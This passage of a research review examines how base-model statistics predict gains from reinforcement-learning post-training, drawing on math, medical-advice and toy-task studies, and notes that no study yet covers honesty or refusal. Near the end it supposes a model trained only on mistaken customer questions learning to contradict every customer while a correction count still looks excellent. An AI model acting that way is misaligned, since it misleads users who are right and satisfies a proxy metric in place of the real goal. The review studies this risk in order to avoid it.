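A team may also want to know which of its prompts will benefit from training. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) collected 18 models, each trained from one of two base models with 1.5 billion parameters, and tested them on up to 1,532 competition math problems. Duan sampled 64 responses per problem from each trained model and usually 256 from each base model. The analysis covers problems that the base model solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of attempts.

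Part of any gain is specific to one training run, so no measurement of the base model could predict it. To estimate how much is predictable, Duan split the runs into two groups, averaged the gain on each problem within each group, and checked how well the groups agreed. This agreement gives a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that any predictor could be expected to reach with the average gain. The ceiling was about 0.9 for both base models, so different training methods largely improved the same problems. The correlation of gains between the two base models was only 0.25, so which problems improve depends heavily on the base model.

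The usual predictors explained little of this pattern. The base model's success rate had correlations of 0.19 and 0.29 with the average gain, and so explained about 4% and 10% of the predictable variation. The probability that the base model assigned to a correct solution was a somewhat better predictor on one of the base models. The success rate of a larger model from the same family explained 30% and 24%, at least as much as any other predictor or combination of predictors.

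Duan found that the gains of one existing checkpoint, which another group had trained from the same base model, predicted a new run's gains better than the earlier signals did. The correlation was 0.52 for one base model and 0.34 for the other, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for all the earlier signals combined. Part of this advantage is artificial, because both gains subtract the same noisy estimate of the base model's success rate. With separate estimates, the checkpoint's correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28, still higher than the 0.28 and 0.16 for the best base-model signal.

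Duan's result is compatible with that of Kang and colleagues, because pass@64 can identify the better starting point for training even if the success rate on a single problem is a poor predictor of how much that problem will improve. Duan also excluded problems with no successes and those above 10%, so the success rates covered a narrow range. The weak correlations show that a 5% success rate is not much more promising than 2%, but they can't show whether 2% is more promising than zero.

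The same signals captured 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in final accuracy, about twice as much as they did for gains. Final accuracy is easier to predict because it partly reflects what the model could do before training.

A developer who uses a popular open model can often find an existing checkpoint, but one with a new model has to do a trial run first. The evidence from these studies concerns success counts, pass@k and the probabilities of known solutions. None of them tested ESS or k-hat as predictors of training results.

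### Recognizing good responses

Base models are often poor at following instructions, so their responses to open-ended requests can look worse than their potential. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, avoid this problem by not asking for responses at all. Their RuDE score is the share of pairs in which a base model prefers a good response over a worse one:

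S = share of pairs with log π_ref(y⁺|x) > log π_ref(y⁻|x)

A strong language model wrote both responses in each pair. The better one, y⁺, met every criterion on a list, such as giving correct facts or recommending a doctor. The worse one, y⁻, was similar in length but failed one to five of them. The researchers built 28,683 pairs from medical, legal and financial questions, complex instructions and creative writing.

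They calculated the score for 16 base models with 4 billion to a trillion parameters and compared it with the performance of each model's instruction-tuned version. The correlations were above 0.90. Scores on common multiple-choice tests correlated only weakly with the instruction-tuned versions' performance on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations.

Their check with reinforcement learning was much smaller. They trained three models for 200 steps on HealthBench, and the final order matched the order of the scores:

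| Base model | RuDE score on medical pairs | Rank after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.6% | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.9% | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7% | 3 |

The score correctly predicted that the 4-billion-parameter model would beat the 7-billion-parameter one, which is encouraging, but a random guess would put three models in the right order one time in six. The lowest score is also below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers presented the two responses as options A and B, and some models may have struggled with that format.

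The score does not measure coverage. If the base model gives a particular correction a probability of one in a trillion and a similar text without the correction one in ten trillion, it ranks the pair correctly, but best-of-N would still almost never find that correction. The score may help in choosing among base models, but the refund team cannot use it to determine whether training will encounter any successes.

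### Why training can disagree with a fixed sample

A diagnostic sample describes the base model at one moment, while a training run keeps drawing new responses. If the team trains with eight responses per prompt and returns to each prompt 500 times, the run draws 4,000 responses to each prompt, compared with 1,000 in the diagnostic sample. Suppose the base model corrects the mistake in 0.1% of its responses. The diagnostic sample then has a 37% chance of containing no correction, but the training run has a 98% chance of producing at least one, even if the model never improves.

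One success may still not be enough. Common algorithms such as GRPO compare the responses within each group, so a group provides no signal if all eight of its responses fail. At a success rate of 0.1%, only 0.8% of groups contain a success, so the first few successes must change the model enough to make the next ones more common. Once they do, progress can be fast, as in the earlier example of reaching a distant target in steps. The long plateau before Qwen2-7B learned the quotation is consistent with this.

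Sampling settings can also cause a disagreement. Yue and colleagues tested models at a temperature of 0.6 but trained their own at 1.0, and the higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common.

What a model learns from one prompt can also change its responses to others, but the diagnostics measure each prompt separately. Suppose the refund team has 200 prompts. The base model corrects the customer's mistake in 5% of responses on ten of them, and in one of 100,000 on the other 190. A count of successes would flag 95% of the prompts. But a training pass that samples eight responses per prompt yields about four corrections, almost all from the ten easier prompts. If the model learns from these to check whether a customer's question rests on a mistake, it may start correcting mistakes on the other prompts too.

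Gemma's result in Qu's experiment is the clearest example of such sharing. The model had solved only 0.3% of the training prompts before training, but afterward it succeeded in nearly half of its attempts at held-out problems. In *OMEGA*, however, models did not reliably transfer what they had learned to problems that combined two skills. Sharing can also do harm, because an update that helps with common problems can make rare solutions to other problems even rarer. This is a likely reason why pass@256 fell in the experiments of Yue and colleagues.

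### Seeding with demonstrations

If a team finds no successes, it can fine-tune the base model on demonstrations to produce some. Fine-tuning on Qu's 100 examples raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 0% to 6.4%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45.2%. In *Select and Improve*, demonstrations of two-part chains were enough for the model to learn longer ones through training. Demonstrations therefore don't have to cover the full behavior if they let the model start succeeding. Fine-tuning also produces a new base model, so the team has to repeat its coverage test.

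The number of demonstrations can be critical. When Qu's models had not learned the second operation separately, 100 combined examples left their success rate at zero before and after reinforcement learning, while 300 were enough for training to start making progress. Their starting rates of 0.1% to 0.5% were no higher than those at which Clay and colleagues saw little progress. Qu's models practiced on many prompts and probably benefited from the few they could already solve.

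The variety of solutions in the training data also matters. Bansal and colleagues used a dataset with an average of 23 worked solutions per problem. Fine-tuning on all of them gave a higher pass@32 than reinforcement learning did, but fine-tuning on only one solution per problem did not.

Too much fine-tuning harms a model's performance. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, it lowered scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. Kang and colleagues found that more passes of fine-tuning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy before reinforcement learning but lowered its accuracy afterward.

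Bansal and colleagues also tried combining the two methods. At each step they calculated one update from demonstrations and another from reinforcement learning, and applied their average. The combination gave the highest pass@32 of the methods that used one solution per problem, and it preserved the model's other abilities. Its pass@1 was lower than that of either method alone, so it suits a developer who plans to draw many responses and select the best.

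### The lack of evidence on alignment behaviors

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with answers that a program can check:

| Study | What the models learned | Largest model trained (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Mathematics, code, problems with images | 32 billion |
| Kang and colleagues | Mathematics | 12 billion |
| Bansal and colleagues | Mathematics | 4 billion |
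| Duan | Competition mathematics | 1.5 billion |
| Clay and colleagues | One quotation and one math problem | 8 billion |
| Qu | Operations on digits | 1.7 billion |
| Li and colleagues | Medical advice | 14 billion |

Only the study by Li and colleagues examines behavior close to alignment. Its criteria include refusing harmful requests, respecting ethical boundaries and adding suitable disclaimers. The researchers report how well each base model recognizes violations of this group of criteria, but not whether that predicts safer behavior after training. None of the studies measured how often a base model was honest or refused a dangerous request, trained it toward that behavior, and compared the initial rate with the result of training.

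The results for mathematics may not carry over to behaviors such as honesty or refusal. A math problem has one correct answer that a program can check, while a reward for honesty is usually only a proxy for it. Base rates may also differ, since a refusal can be a single short sentence that many models already produce often, in which case coverage would rarely limit training.

Many alignment behaviors are also right on some prompts and wrong on others. If the refund team trains only on questions that contain a mistake, the model may learn to contradict every customer. A count of corrections would look excellent before and after training. The team should include questions from customers who are right about their refund, and count how often the model answers without correcting them.

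Clay and colleagues' method would work for a direct test. Researchers could fine-tune one model into versions that correct a customer's mistake in 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% of responses, train them all with the same reinforcement learning, and measure how often each version makes corrections on new questions with and without mistakes. Several runs per version would show how much the outcome depends on chance, which matters most at the lowest rates.
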